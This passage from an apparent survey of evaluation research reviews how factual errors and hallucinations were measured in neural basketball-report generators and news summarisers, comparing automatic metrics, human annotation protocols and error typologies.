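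In the second study, three different raters scored each of 30 summaries from 1 to 7 on how natural the order of the facts was. All the generated texts in both studies came from greedy search, and neither study included the template.

| Source of the text | Supported facts per sentence | Contradicted facts per sentence | Supported share of the two | Order rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 2.04 | 0.70 | 74% | 5.19 |
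| Joint copy | 1.65 | 2.31 | 42% | 3.90 |
| Joint copy + reconstruction | 2.33 | 1.83 | 56% | 4.43 |
| Joint copy + reconstruction + distance penalty | 2.43 | 1.16 | 68% | 4.18 |
| Conditional copy | 3.05 | 1.48 | 67% | 4.03 |

The fourth column gives supported facts as a share of all facts that raters marked as supported or contradicted. For the networks, this share is within about seven points of the RG precision on the development games, which is fairly good agreement between an automatic extractor and paid raters. Joint copy ranks last on both measures, but the top-ranked model differs. The raters marked fewer contradictions with the distance penalty than with conditional copy, but also fewer supported facts.

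Human writers had significantly fewer contradictions than every network except the one with the distance penalty, which also did significantly better than plain joint copy on both counts. That network averaged 1.16 contradictions to the human writers' 0.70, and a larger study might well have found this difference significant, so the result does not show that the network was as accurate as a journalist.

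Taken literally, the 0.70 means that professional sportswriters contradicted the statistics about twice in every three sentences, which is surprising. Some of these contradictions may be real slips, but raters may also have misread a table, or marked a claim as contradicted when the table didn't cover it. The swapped team names in some tables could also have made correct scores look false. The figure is better read as a rough indication of how much error the method produces. Even so, joint copy's 2.31 contradictions per sentence are more than three times as many.

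In the ordering study, human writers averaged 5.19 and the networks between 3.90 and 4.43, but no difference between any two sources was statistically significant. The study used 30 summaries from five sources, or about six per source if evenly divided, so it could have detected only a very large difference. It does not show that the networks arranged facts as naturally as people do.

Neither study asked raters what a summary had left out, so the 2017 evidence on completeness comes entirely from the automatic comparison with the reference summaries.

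### The Jazz and the Rockets

Wiseman and colleagues printed one summary by their best system, conditional copy with beam search, about a game between the Utah Jazz and the Houston Rockets. It sounds like a sports report, with a quick start, a duo of leading players and a team that shoots "19 percent from deep", which is correct basketball idiom. In the summary, the Jazz win 117–91 on a Wednesday in Salt Lake City.

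The details point to a real game, which Houston won 117–91 at home on Wednesday 15 April 2015. The summary's source table may have been one of those with swapped team names, in which case the network could have taken the wrong winner from it. Several of the other errors would still be errors even if the names were swapped.

Some errors are copying errors, in which a number comes from the table but belongs to something else. The summary gives both teams a record of 38 wins and 26 losses. After that game the Jazz had won 38 and lost 44, and the Rockets had won 56 and lost 26. The network apparently combined the Jazz's wins with the Rockets' losses and used the result for both teams. The copy mechanism doesn't prevent this, because 38 and 26 are both in the table.

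The figures for the Jazz forward Derrick Favors do not fit together either. The summary has Favors making two of six shots, none of them three-pointers, and scoring a game-high 15 points. Those two baskets are worth four points, so the other eleven would have to come from free throws. Houston's James Harden scored 16, so 15 was not the game high.

The semantic errors are statements that make no sense regardless of what the table contains. In the summary, the Rockets "were able to out-rebound the Rockets 49 - 49". A team cannot out-rebound itself, and 49–49 is a tie. The summary then attributes the victory to this supposed advantage, apparently meaning a Rockets victory, although its first sentence has them losing by 26 points. It also names Harden as one of the two players who led the Jazz. Each phrase is ordinary in a basketball report, and the decoder produced each one as a likely continuation,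 but the base model has no step that checks whether two sentences can both be true.

Finally, the summary includes an invented detail, that the victory came "in front of their home crowd". Wiseman and colleagues classed this as a hallucination, because the phrase is common in such reports and nothing in the box score or line score supports it. They also called it incorrect. But if "their" refers to the Rockets, the phrase happens to be true of the game in April 2015, although it contradicts the summary's opening, which puts the game in Salt Lake City. The network received a marker for the home team with each record, so it had some information about the location, even if the tables did not.

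Wiseman and colleagues expected their metrics to catch many of these mistakes. They gave "four assists" as an example of an RG error, the wrong win-loss records as a CS error, and the repeated rebounds as something that could lower CO. All three metrics miss the phrase about the home crowd, because it contains no number. They also miss the error of placing Harden on the wrong team.

### Two corrections

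Two faults in the original work affect how far its numbers can be trusted. The first, the swapped team names, affected only some of the line scores, according to the dataset's documentation (reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software). Player statistics, which make up most of the table and most of the template's output, were unaffected.

Swapped names harmed training as well as scoring. The report on Atlanta and Miami names both teams in its opening sentence, so the rule for labelling copied words would have accepted Miami's record as the source of Atlanta's 103 points. Training on this example would have taught the network to write the loser's score in place of the winner's.

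The second fault was that the metrics code dropped numbers written as words. RotoWire writers often spell out small numbers. One credits the Miami centre Hassan Whiteside with "eight points, 12 rebounds and one blocks", and a program that ignores number words would find only the rebounds. It would also miss Wiseman and colleagues' own example of an RG error, "four assists" in the Jazz summary. Small numbers are common in these reports, particularly for assists, blocks and steals, so the original counts were far too low.

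The revised test scores for the best 2017 system are higher on every measure:

| Measure | Published in 2017 | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| RG precision | 71.82% | 74.80% |
| RG count | 12.82 | 23.72 |
| CS recall | 27.16% | 36.18% |

The system's BLEU score also changed, from 14.49 to 14.19. BLEU does not use the extractor, so the revised figures probably come from newly generated summaries and not just from a recount of the old ones. The figures therefore don't show how much each correction contributed to the improvement.

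The largest change is the increase in the number of extracted facts. Under the published scores, a typical summary had about 18, of which five were wrong. Under the revised scores, it had about 32, of which eight were wrong. The network stated nearly twice as many correct facts as the original paper reported, but its summaries also contained more errors.

The template still scored higher when later researchers rescored both systems and counted repeated facts as well. Its RG precision was 99.9%, against 75.1% for the best 2017 network, and its CS recall was 57.7%, against 36.3%. The gap in recall fell from nearly 38 percentage points in the original results to about 21. The original gap exaggerated the network's omissions because the template writes its statistics as numerals, which the faulty code could read, while the networks had learned from writers who often wrote numbers as words.

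The case against perplexity does not depend on the precise counts. To overturn it, the corrections would have to remove a gap of 24 percentage points between two networks with the same perplexity. The raters, who had no trouble reading number words, found a gap of about the same size. Conditional copy's advantage over plain joint copy is secure for the same reason. Its advantage over the network with the distance penalty is less certain, because the raters judged those two about equally accurate.

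The best network of 2017 got about a quarter of its checkable facts wrong and left out nearly two-thirds of those in the human summaries.

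## Fact-checking the same basketball systems by hand

The 2017 accuracy figures came from an extractor that reads only names and numbers, and from paid workers who compared single sentences with the tables. In 2020, Thomson and Reiter had people who knew basketball list every mistake in whole summaries, including some by the 2017 system. They found about 20 mistakes in a typical 289-word summary.

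### How the protocol works

Three annotators each read the summary, mark every error, assign it to one of six categories and write a correction where they can. The researchers then combine the three lists, keeping only the errors that a majority marked. They also tried five annotators, which cost more and made little difference to the results.

The work takes patience and knowledge of the sport, so Thomson and Reiter screened the annotators they recruited on Mechanical Turk. Applicants needed a high rating on the platform and a US bachelor's degree. They also had to find at least 70% of the errors in a summary the researchers had already checked. Of the 18 people who took this test, ten made no effort, four failed, and one passed but did no further work. The other three each annotated every summary, earning $8 for each one. With Amazon's 20% fee, a summary cost just under $30, and it also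 took half an hour of a researcher's time.

Annotators can often correct a false sentence in more than one way. Suppose a summary credits Lou Williams with 30 points and six rebounds, but those figures belong to Solomon Hill. An annotator could fix this with one correction to the name or two corrections to the numbers. Under the instructions, annotators choose the fewest corrections, so this sentence contains one error.

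The protocol measures accuracy only. A summary that never mentioned the final score would get no error for the omission.

### Checking against the world instead of the table

The annotators marked statements that are false in the world, whether or not the system's data covered them. The protocol therefore tests whether a summary is factual, unlike RG, which checks only whether it is faithful to the input data.

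The two tests give different results when a system guesses correctly. The systems had no data about future games, so any sentence that names the Phoenix Suns' next opponent is an extrinsic hallucination. Under the protocol, the sentence is an error only if it names the wrong team.

Thomson and Reiter thought that checking statements against real-world facts, rather than against a system's input, was closer to what readers want. A table may record that the Memphis Grizzlies played at home without naming the city, and a writer who adds "in Memphis" will almost always be right. This approach is also easier for annotators, who can use their own knowledge and public statistics sites without checking each system's input. Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan (2023), in *Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text*, add that when a system draws on the internet, it is almost impossible to specify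 its input.

The drawback of this rule is that an invented statement counts as correct if it happens to be true. This mattered little for these systems, because their guesses about the next game were usually wrong. Some RotoWire tables also have the team names swapped. An annotator using an outside site would still recognise a correct score, but would count an error against a system that faithfully reported a swapped table.

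Thomson and Reiter illustrate their categories with a short text about the Grizzlies' win over the Suns in November 2014. They assembled it from several systems' output, with some editing, and its five sentences contain twelve errors:

| Category | What it covers | Errors in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Wrong figures, in digits or words | The Grizzlies' record is 5–2 (really 5–0); they lead the first half 59–42 (really trailed 46–52) |
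| Name | Wrong people, teams, places or days | Monday (Wednesday); Talking Stick Resort Arena (US Airways Center); the Suns play the Boston Celtics next (the Sacramento Kings) |
| Word | Any other wrong word | The Grizzlies had a "strong" first half and "out-scored" the Suns in it; Marc Gasol was "leading" the team (Mike Conley scored more); the Suns play next "on the road" (at home) |
| Context | True but misleading where it stands | Isaiah Thomas "added" 15 points, apparently for the Grizzlies (he played for the Suns) |
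| Not checkable | Claims that annotators cannot check, or not in reasonable time | Thomas's scoring average for the season so far |
| Other | Anything else, such as nonsense | None |

The false account of the first half counts as four errors, two in numbers and two in words, so the total measures individual errors rather than false sentences. RG would score the context error as a success, because Thomas did score 15 points and the table records it.

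"Not checkable" claims may be true, but in these systems' output they usually seemed to be false. Later researchers have adapted the scheme. For example, in *Input Matters*, Sundararajan, Sripada and Reiter (2025) separate unsupported opinions from wrong words that an annotator can verify.

### About 20 errors per summary

The 2020 study covered 21 summaries, seven from each of three systems. The first was the 2017 system. The second, by Puduppully and colleagues (2019), plans the content before writing. The third, by Rebuffel and colleagues (2020), groups each player's or team's statistics together when it reads the table.

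The annotators found 418 errors, or about one for every 15 words:

- 184 wrong numbers
- 105 wrong names
- 80 wrong words
- 19 context errors
- 6 claims they could not check
- 3 other errors
- 21 errors on whose category there was no majority

Agreement on the type of error was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect). All three annotators agreed on 124 of the 184 number errors but only 29 of the 80 word errors. Most disagreements arose because one annotator had not marked an error. Thomson and Reiter inspected these cases and judged that the annotator had usually just missed it.

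The 2017 system averaged 20.3 errors per summary, the planning system 20.9 and the third system 15.0. These figures are a weak basis for ranking the three, because each system wrote about different games and seven summaries is a small sample.

A larger set followed. For a competition in 2021, described in Thomson and Reiter (2021), *Generation Challenges*, the same three annotators marked 90 summaries, 30 from each system. These are the averages per summary, after a later check removed doubtful errors:

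| System | Number | Name | Word | Context | Not checkable | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiseman and colleagues (2017) | 10.33 | 6.50 | 6.30 | 0.17 | 1.03 | 0.00 | 24.33 |
| Puduppully and colleagues (2019) | 7.50 | 5.67 | 4.37 | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.00 | 18.80 |
| Rebuffel and colleagues (2020) | 4.67 | 5.53 | 4.63 | 1.13 | 0.83 | 0.03 | 16.83 |

In a larger sample of summaries, the planning system no longer looks worse than the 2017 system. Most of the improvement over the three years is in numbers. The newest system made fewer than half as many number errors as the oldest, while errors in names fell much less.

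Name errors rise sharply in the last sentence of a summary, where a basketball report usually announces each team's next game. The input tables did not include the schedule, so the systems produced an opponent and a day with no data to support them. Better handling of the tables cannot fix these errors. Of the 317 name errors in the 60 summaries that Thomson and Reiter analysed in detail, 162 were wrong teams, 128 were wrong days of the week and only 21 were wrong players.

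Apart from that jump, errors were no more common late in a summary than early in it, even though a decoder takes its own earlier mistakes as input and could compound them.

#### How reliable are the counts?

Thomson and colleagues rechecked the 1,836 errors in the 90 summaries. They accepted 1,040 because all three annotators had marked exactly the same words and chosen the same category. They showed the other 796 to four people, and for 759 of these, at least three of the four confirmed the error. In total, about 98% of the errors were accepted or confirmed. The check was not fully independent because three of the four people had been the original annotators, although nobody told them what they had marked the first time.

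Each of the three annotators found 82% to 87% of the confirmed errors, and any two together found at least 95%. These figures are somewhat too high, because the list omits any error that all three missed. In a better test, the researchers planted 355 simple errors in 40 human-written RotoWire summaries, and at least two annotators found 94% of them. Subtler errors are presumably harder to find, so the true totals may be a little higher than the table shows.

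In the same 40 summaries, the annotators found 63 mistakes made by the human writers, or 1.58 per summary, excluding planted errors and claims nobody could check. One writer put 43 minutes instead of 34 and credited a player with a "game-high" 28 points when an opponent had scored 36. The human summaries also averaged 3.25 uncheckable claims, about three times as many as the systems' summaries, probably because the writers could draw on first-hand and historical knowledge.

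In 2017, raters found about twice as many contradictions per sentence in the best network's text as in human text. The Aberdeen counts show a larger gap. With uncheckable claims excluded, the 2017 system made about 15 times as many errors per summary as human writers, and the newest system made about ten times as many.

Much of the difference comes from the results for human-written text. The 2017 raters reported 0.70 contradictions per human-written sentence, whereas the 63 mistakes in these 556 sentences come to 0.11 per sentence. The two methods count differently, but a gap this large suggests that most of the contradictions marked in 2017 were not the writers' mistakes.

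Thomson and Reiter estimated that a published sports story would need to have fewer than one error, and preferably no more than 0.1. For medical reports that support clinical decisions, they put the limit at about 0.001 errors per report. These limits are the researchers' own judgements and do not come from a survey of editors or doctors. The human writers exceeded even the looser sports limit, and all three systems exceeded it by a wide margin.

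### What RG missed

With a list of known errors, Thomson and Reiter could test RG itself. They ran it on the same texts and compared the errors it reported with those the annotators had marked:

| Type of error | Share of annotators' errors that RG found | Share of RG's reports that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 34.3% | 57.1% |
| Name | 38.8% | 75.5% |
| Word, context, not checkable, other | None | – |

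At these rates RG would have found about 104 (a quarter) of the 418 errors. Over 40% of the number errors it reported were false alarms, meaning they were not on the annotators' list.

The test favoured RG. The researchers used an extended version of RG that also covered days of the week and future opponents. They also gave RG credit when it reported several wrong numbers where the annotators had marked a single wrong name.

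Half-time scores show one reason for the poor result. One summary described the Toronto Raptors "out-scoring the Heat 64-52 in the first half alone". The systems' tables contained points for each quarter and for the whole game, but not for each half, so RG has no record type for first-half points. Checking the claim requires adding the points from the first two quarters, which RG does not do.

A player has a double-double after reaching at least ten in exactly two of five statistics: points, rebounds, assists, blocks and steals. RG finds no pair to classify in "Solomon Hill posted a double-double" because the sentence contains no number, although the table has everything needed to check the claim. The term is common in basketball reports, and the three systems almost always used it incorrectly.

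Other claims depend on information from outside the game. One summary gave Hassan Whiteside a combined 37 points over two games, when the correct total was 33. RG cannot detect this mistake because it has no data from the previous game.

Another weakness is the classifier's training data, which, as Thomson and colleagues point out, contains no examples of hallucination. The classifier therefore has to recognise false claims from their resemblance to true ones.

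Wiseman and colleagues assumed that extraction is easier than generation. This is plausible for a plain statement such as "Hill scored 30 points", but many of the systems' errors were in claims that required arithmetic, a definition or data from another game. These errors make the close agreement between RG and the 2017 raters less reassuring, because both compared the text with the table and could overlook claims the table did not cover.

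High RG scores were therefore misleading. The two newer systems had RG precision above 87%, but their summaries averaged 18.8 and 16.8 errors.

### The 2021 competition to find errors automatically

At $30 a summary, the protocol is too expensive for routine use, so Thomson and Reiter invited other researchers to develop cheaper methods. They released 60 of the 90 annotated summaries for training and kept the other 30, which contained 622 errors, for testing. Each submitted method had to report the position and category of each error. Its recall was the share of the annotated errors it found, and its precision was the share of its reported errors that matched annotated ones.

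Four teams took part. The best fully automatic method, from Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University, had a recall of 0.69 and a precision of 0.76. The other automatic methods had recalls of 0.52, 0.50 and 0.08, and none had a precision above 0.50. A hybrid method from Laval University, in which a person reviewed a program's suggestions, had a recall of 0.84 and a precision of 0.88.

Kasner, Mille and Dušek (2021), in *Text-in-Context*, describe how the best automatic method works:

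1. A rule-based program turns the table into simple sentences. It also works out facts that the table only implies, including half-time scores and double-doubles.
2. For each sentence of the summary, a second program selects up to 40 of these factual sentences that are closest to it in meaning.
3. A language model called RoBERTa reads the selected facts alongside the sentence and labels each word as correct or as a particular type of error.

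The first step supplies some of the facts that RG lacked, but the method still needed human annotation. Kasner and colleagues could generate unlimited training examples by inserting wrong names and numbers into human-written summaries. In development tests, however, a model trained only on these examples found 17% of the real errors. Adding the annotated summaries raised this to 61%.

In *Shared Task in Evaluating Accuracy*, Garneau and Lamontagne (2021) describe a hybrid method that used simple rules to flag names and numbers that did not match the table. Basic text classifiers flagged other suspicious words. One person then reviewed each summary in 10 to 15 minutes, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for each of the three annotators in the full protocol.

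The clearest benefit of the flags was the time saved, but it is unclear how much they helped overall because nobody did the same work without them. The reviewer began with little knowledge of basketball and improved with practice, from a precision of 0.49 on the training summaries to 0.88 on the test summaries. The reviewer's recall of 0.84 was also about the same as that of one of the original annotators, who worked unaided.

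The methods differed most on errors that depend on meaning. This table gives the recall for each category, with RG's results on the earlier 21 summaries for comparison:

| Category | RG | Best automatic method | Hybrid method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Name | 0.39 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Word | 0 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Context | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Not checkable | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Other | 0 | 0 | 0 |

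The best automatic method found no context errors because it examines each sentence separately. A reader can spot the error in "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", for example, only by reading the sentence before it.

Every automatic method missed the same 84 of the 622 errors. Thomson and Reiter sorted them by the kind of sentence they appeared in:

- **Simple statements (27 errors).** One summary gave Eric Gordon's statistics to Buddy Hield.
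- **Comparisons between teams (26).** One had the Nets "out-scoring the Kings 28-28" in the first quarter.
- **"Only other" (14).** One summary called Ben McLemore the "only other Net to reach double figures in points". A checker has to establish that McLemore played for the Nets and scored at least ten, find every other Net who did, and confirm that the summary has already mentioned them all.
- **Facts from outside the game (11).** These were mostly averages over earlier games.
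- **Groups of players (6).** These sentences wrongly described a duo or a similar group.

The 84 errors that every method missed are only 14% of the total. Combining all the methods would catch the other 86%, but it would also combine their false alarms. The best single method missed about 190 errors. Ordinary numbers made up a third of all the errors but only 8% of the 84, so if a summarisation system learned to copy its statistics correctly, a larger proportion of its remaining errors would be ones these methods cannot find.

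## Unsupported content in summaries of news articles

A news article, unlike a table, has no list of records to check a summary against. To verify a sentence about an election, a checker has to find the relevant passages, which probably use different words, and decide whether together they support the claim. People often find this hard. In *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019) assembled 373 pairs of summary sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary of the same article sentence. Crowdworkers preferred the incorrect one in 16% of the pairs.

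Researchers therefore measured error rates in article summaries by having people judge them. The four main studies of this kind appeared between 2017 and 2021, before large language models took over the task, so their rates are not a guide to current summarisers.

### Headlines and highlights

Cao, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Faithful to the Original*, used Gigaword, a collection of nearly four million pairs of news sentences and headlines. The system had to turn the first sentence of an article, about 31 words on average, into a headline of about eight. The researchers judged the output of a standard encoder-decoder model with attention on a sample of 100 test sentences, marking 68 headlines as faithful, 27 as fake and 5 as too incomplete to judge. With a sample of this size, the true share of fakes could be anywhere from about 19% to 36%.

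One source sentence reported that the return of Bosnian Muslim refugees had been postponed because the UN refugee agency had pulled out of a joint scheme. The system's headline began "bosnian moslems postponed" and said the agency had pulled out of Bosnia, rather than the scheme. The model tended to treat whichever words were near a verb as its subject or object. The headline contained four of the five words in the reference, "repatriation of bosnian moslems postponed", so its ROUGE-1 score, which is based on matching single words, was 57, far above the system's average of 34. A modified model from the same study produced only 6 fake summaries.

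Falke and colleagues moved from single sentences to whole articles. They used CNN/DailyMail, which has over 300,000 news articles and uses their bullet-point highlights as reference summaries. They took 100 summaries from each of three systems and showed every sentence, alongside the article, to nine crowdworkers, who decided whether it was "correct given the information in the article". A sentence was incorrect if it contradicted the article or added information to it, and one incorrect sentence made the whole summary incorrect.

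| System | Incorrect summaries | ROUGE-1 | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 8% | 39.5 | 59.7 |
| Hybrid extractive-abstractive | 26% | 40.9 | 72.1 |
| Bottom-up | 25% | 41.5 | 54.4 |

The pointer-generator, an encoder-decoder model that can copy words from the article, had the lowest ROUGE score and by far the fewest errors. Falke and colleagues attribute the difference in errors to the other two systems using more new wording. Length does not explain it, because the bottom-up system wrote the shortest summaries.

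Some of the errors are absurd. One summary said the infant Prince George was due to give birth, because the system had joined his name to a clause about his mother. Others would go unnoticed by most readers. One article discussed what would happen if a federal judge approved new training materials for the New York police. The summary dropped the "if" and said the judge had approved them.

### Journalists' own sentences as the standard

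Maynez and colleagues chose XSum, a dataset on which copying from the article doesn't work. It contains 226,711 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence introduction that its journalist wrote. The system receives the article without that sentence and has to produce it.

The study covered 500 articles. For each one, three trained annotators read summaries from four systems and the journalist's own sentence, 2,500 summaries in all, and marked every unsupported word as an intrinsic or an extrinsic hallucination. A summary counted as hallucinated only if all three had marked at least one word in common.

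In a second round, annotators used Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the summaries with unsupported content were nevertheless true. The last column of the table gives the share that all three judged true:

| Author of the summary | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Neither | Unsupported but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 24.7% | 2.6% |
| Convolutional network | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 21.5% | 5.4% |
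| Transformer, not pretrained | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 20.7% | 4.6% |
| Transformer, pretrained | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 26.9% | 7.8% |
| BBC journalists | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | 23.1% | not checked |

About three-quarters of the systems' summaries contained something the article did not support, and the figure would be higher if annotators had not been required to agree unanimously. The second round covered 1,869 of the 2,000 machine-written summaries (93%), apparently because a summary was included if even one annotator had marked it.

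The journalists had the highest rate of extrinsic hallucination and by far the lowest rate of intrinsic hallucination, at 7.4%. Readers see a journalist's introduction first, so the rest of the article does not need to repeat it. Some of the intrinsic hallucinations are also harmless. Maynez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of the president without connecting them, and a journalist who writes "President Obama". They assumed, without checking, that the journalists' additions were true. Most of them probably were, although the basketball writers in the Aberdeen study averaged more than one mistake per report.

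#### The effect of pretraining

A pretrained model learns from a large amount of general text before it is trained to summarise. The pretrained transformer started from BERT, a language model trained in this way. The other transformer was the same size but started from random numbers. Pretraining raised the share of faithful summaries from 20.7% to 26.9%. The share that were either faithful or unanimously judged true rose more, from 25.3% to 34.7%, which suggests that the model had learned some knowledge of the world.

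Extrinsic hallucinations appeared in a slightly higher share of the pretrained system's summaries than of the pointer-generator's, but the unsupported passages were shorter, averaging about six words instead of eight and a half. Annotators marked 9,302 of the pretrained system's words as extrinsic, compared with 12,075 of the pointer-generator's. The share of summaries does not reflect this difference, because a summary with one invented first name counts the same as one with an entirely invented sentence.

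These results come from only one pretrained system. The researchers had a second, based on GPT, but left it out of the human study because its ROUGE scores were poor.

#### ROUGE and faithfulness

The study found that ROUGE is a weak guide to faithfulness, which makes ROUGE scores a poor basis for leaving a system out. The correlation between summaries' ROUGE scores and the annotators' judgements of faithfulness was between 0.16 and 0.20, where 1 means that both rank the summaries in the same order. The correlation was 0.43 for an entailment model, which estimates whether the article implies the summary.

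An inaccurate summary can still get a high ROUGE score. For an article about Zac Goldsmith's nomination, the pointer-generator's summary began "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". The first name, party and election victory are all wrong, yet the summary's ROUGE-1 score was 45.7, above the best system's average of 38.4. The pretrained transformer's accurate summary of the same article scored 66.7, so ROUGE ranked these two summaries correctly, but the pointer-generator's score alone would not have revealed the errors.

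### The FRANK typology

A single label for a whole summary does not show what went wrong. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, divided errors into seven categories according to which part of the meaning is wrong. Their examples use a short text in which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, after an outbreak in 2014. In the text, scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA, identify possible vaccines and then run successful trials. The text also describes a COVID-19 vaccine as unlikely within the year, although trials have begun.

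| Category | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | The verb or relation | The FDA *rejected* the Ebola vaccine |
| Entity | Who or what is involved | The FDA approved the *COVID-19* vaccine in 2019 |
| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in *2014* |
| Coreference | A pronoun with a wrong or missing referent | "*They* say a vaccine for COVID-19 is unlikely", with no mention of scientists |
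| Discourse link | The order or causal link between statements | Scientists run the trials and *then* sequence the DNA |
| Out of article | Content that the article does not contain | *China* has started trials of a COVID-19 vaccine |
| Grammar | The sentence is too garbled to have a clear meaning | "The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started" |

The first five error types are mostly intrinsic hallucinations, and the sixth is extrinsic. The seventh, an unintelligible sentence, has no equivalent in the earlier scheme. Pagnoni and colleagues count it as an error because nobody can verify it.

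They applied the typology to summaries of 250 articles from each of the two datasets, using five systems for CNN/DailyMail and four for XSum, for a total of 2,250 summaries. Three crowdworkers judged each sentence and chose a category for any error. The crowdworkers had to score over 85% on a qualifying test, and the researchers continued to check their work by including sentences with planted errors. By majority judgement, 60% of the summaries contained at least one error, with rates of 43% on CNN/DailyMail and 92% on XSum.

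The workers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.58 on whether a sentence contained an error and 0.39 on the category of error when all three saw one. Their majority verdict was much more reliable than any one worker's, with a kappa of 0.86 against an expert on a sample of 20 summaries. They most often overlooked coreference errors. When two workers marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third had seen no error about 70% of the time. Someone who has just read the article may not notice that a pronoun in the summary refers to people the summary never mentions.

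Several of these systems had already appeared in the earlier studies, so it is possible to compare the results:

| System | Dataset | Falke or Maynez and colleagues | Pagnoni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | CNN/DailyMail | 8% | 26.5% |
| Bottom-up | CNN/DailyMail | 25% | 62.6% |
| Pointer-generator | XSum | 75.3% | 96.9% |
| Convolutional network | XSum | 78.5% | 89.8% |
| Transformer, not pretrained | XSum | 79.3% | 96.9% |
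| Transformer, pretrained | XSum | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The later rates are higher in every row, and about three times as high in the first. The samples of articles differ, but the annotation rules probably matter more. On XSum, Maynez and colleagues required three annotators to agree on the same word, while Pagnoni and colleagues required two out of three to find an error in the sentence. On CNN/DailyMail, coreference and grammar errors were among the pointer-generator's most common faults, and workers who were asked only whether a sentence was correct may well have accepted a vague "he". An error rate from one of these studies is therefore useful for comparing systems within that study, but can't be carried over to another.

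### Why rates differ between XSum and CNN/DailyMail

The rates of 43% and 92% are per summary, and the gap between the datasets is even larger per sentence. CNN/DailyMail summaries have three sentences on average, while XSum summaries have one. If errors occurred independently in each sentence, a rate of 43% per CNN/DailyMail summary would mean about 17% per sentence.

Copying explains much of the difference in error rates between CNN/DailyMail and XSum. Cao describes CNN/DailyMail as the more extractive of the two, and a system trained on its highlights learns to copy sentences from the article. The pointer-generator often copied whole sentences, and its error rate was 26.5%. On XSum, the same design had to combine information from different parts of the article into one new sentence, and its error rate was 96.9%. Falke and colleagues found a similar pattern within a single dataset, where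 the systems that reworded more made about three times as many errors.

Systems trained on XSum also learn to add unsupported content because most of the introductions used as reference summaries contain something absent from the article. Consistent with this, out-of-article errors made up 34% to 45% of each system's errors on XSum, but no more than 17% on CNN/DailyMail, where wrong entities were the most common error.

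Pretraining also helped far more on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum. The two pretrained systems tested on CNN/DailyMail made errors in about a quarter of their summaries, compared with 62.6% for the bottom-up system. On XSum, the pretrained transformer still made errors in 83.7%. Maynez and colleagues had reasoned that if hallucination was a problem in one-sentence summaries, it must also be a problem in longer ones, which are harder to write. The longer summaries did have a problem, with an error rate of 43%, but they were more accurate than the one-sentence summaries. Accuracy seems to depend more on the amount of rewriting than on length.

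### Whether a true addition is an error

These rates also depend on how a study treats content that is true but missing from the article. Falke and colleagues counted it as an error, on the principle that the source should entail everything in a summary, and Pagnoni and colleagues did the same. The rule is simple to apply because annotators need only the article, and their verdicts do not depend on how hard anyone searched for evidence. It also suits readers who want to know what a particular document contains.

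In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) argued that this rule treats useful background as invention. An XSum article about asylum seekers referred only to "Mr Juncker". The system's summary called him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which was correct and would help a reader who did not recognise the name. Another article reported that a dog walker had found a chameleon in Marl Park, and the summary correctly placed the park in Cardiff. But the system also named the wrong cafe in a summary about the Sydney siege, and a reader could not tell from the wording that this addition was wrong and the other two were correct.

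To find out how common each kind was, the researchers checked every name, place, date and number in 800 XSum summaries by BART, a pretrained model. If they could find no evidence either way, they counted the addition as false. Their figures show how much the choice of rule matters:

| Judgement | Number | Source-only rule | Rule that allows true additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | correct | correct |
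| Addition, true | 441 | error | correct |
| Addition, false or unverifiable | 421 | error | error |
| Distorts the article | 55 | error | error |
| **Error rate** | **2,838** | **32.3%** | **16.8%** |

Allowing true additions cuts the error rate almost exactly in half, although not a word of the summaries has changed.

About half of the details BART added were true, whereas annotators in the study by Maynez and colleagues accepted only about a tenth of the pretrained transformer's unsupported summaries as true. BART was a newer and stronger model, but the two studies also counted different things. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as true only if all three annotators agreed that it was, and a single false detail made the whole summary false. In the later study, annotators judged each name or number separately.

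Tolerating unsupported additions is easier to justify if the true ones can be separated from the false ones, and Cao, Dong and Cheung built a classifier to do this. When it labelled an addition as true, it was right about 61% of the time. True additions can also go out of date. Juncker left office in 2019, and a model that learned his title from older articles might well use it in a summary of a later story.

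#### The same dispute with language models

More recent studies have tried to avoid the choice by labelling true additions separately. In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), experts labelled 660 summaries by ten language models. They called unsupported content "benign" if a reader would accept or welcome it, "questionable" if people might disagree about whether it was a hallucination, and otherwise "unwanted". Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had unwanted content in 49% of its summaries, the fourth-lowest rate. When questionable and benign content was also counted, its rate rose to 84% and it fell to joint seventh. The change in rank is more informative than either rate, because the researchers chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, which made both rates far higher than they would be on ordinary articles.

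A label that depends on what readers would welcome is hard to apply consistently. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, replaced it with a logical test. For a document $D$, outside knowledge $E$ and a summary sentence $s$, the sentence is "out-dependent" if

$$D \nvDash s \quad \text{and} \quad E \cup D \vDash s$$

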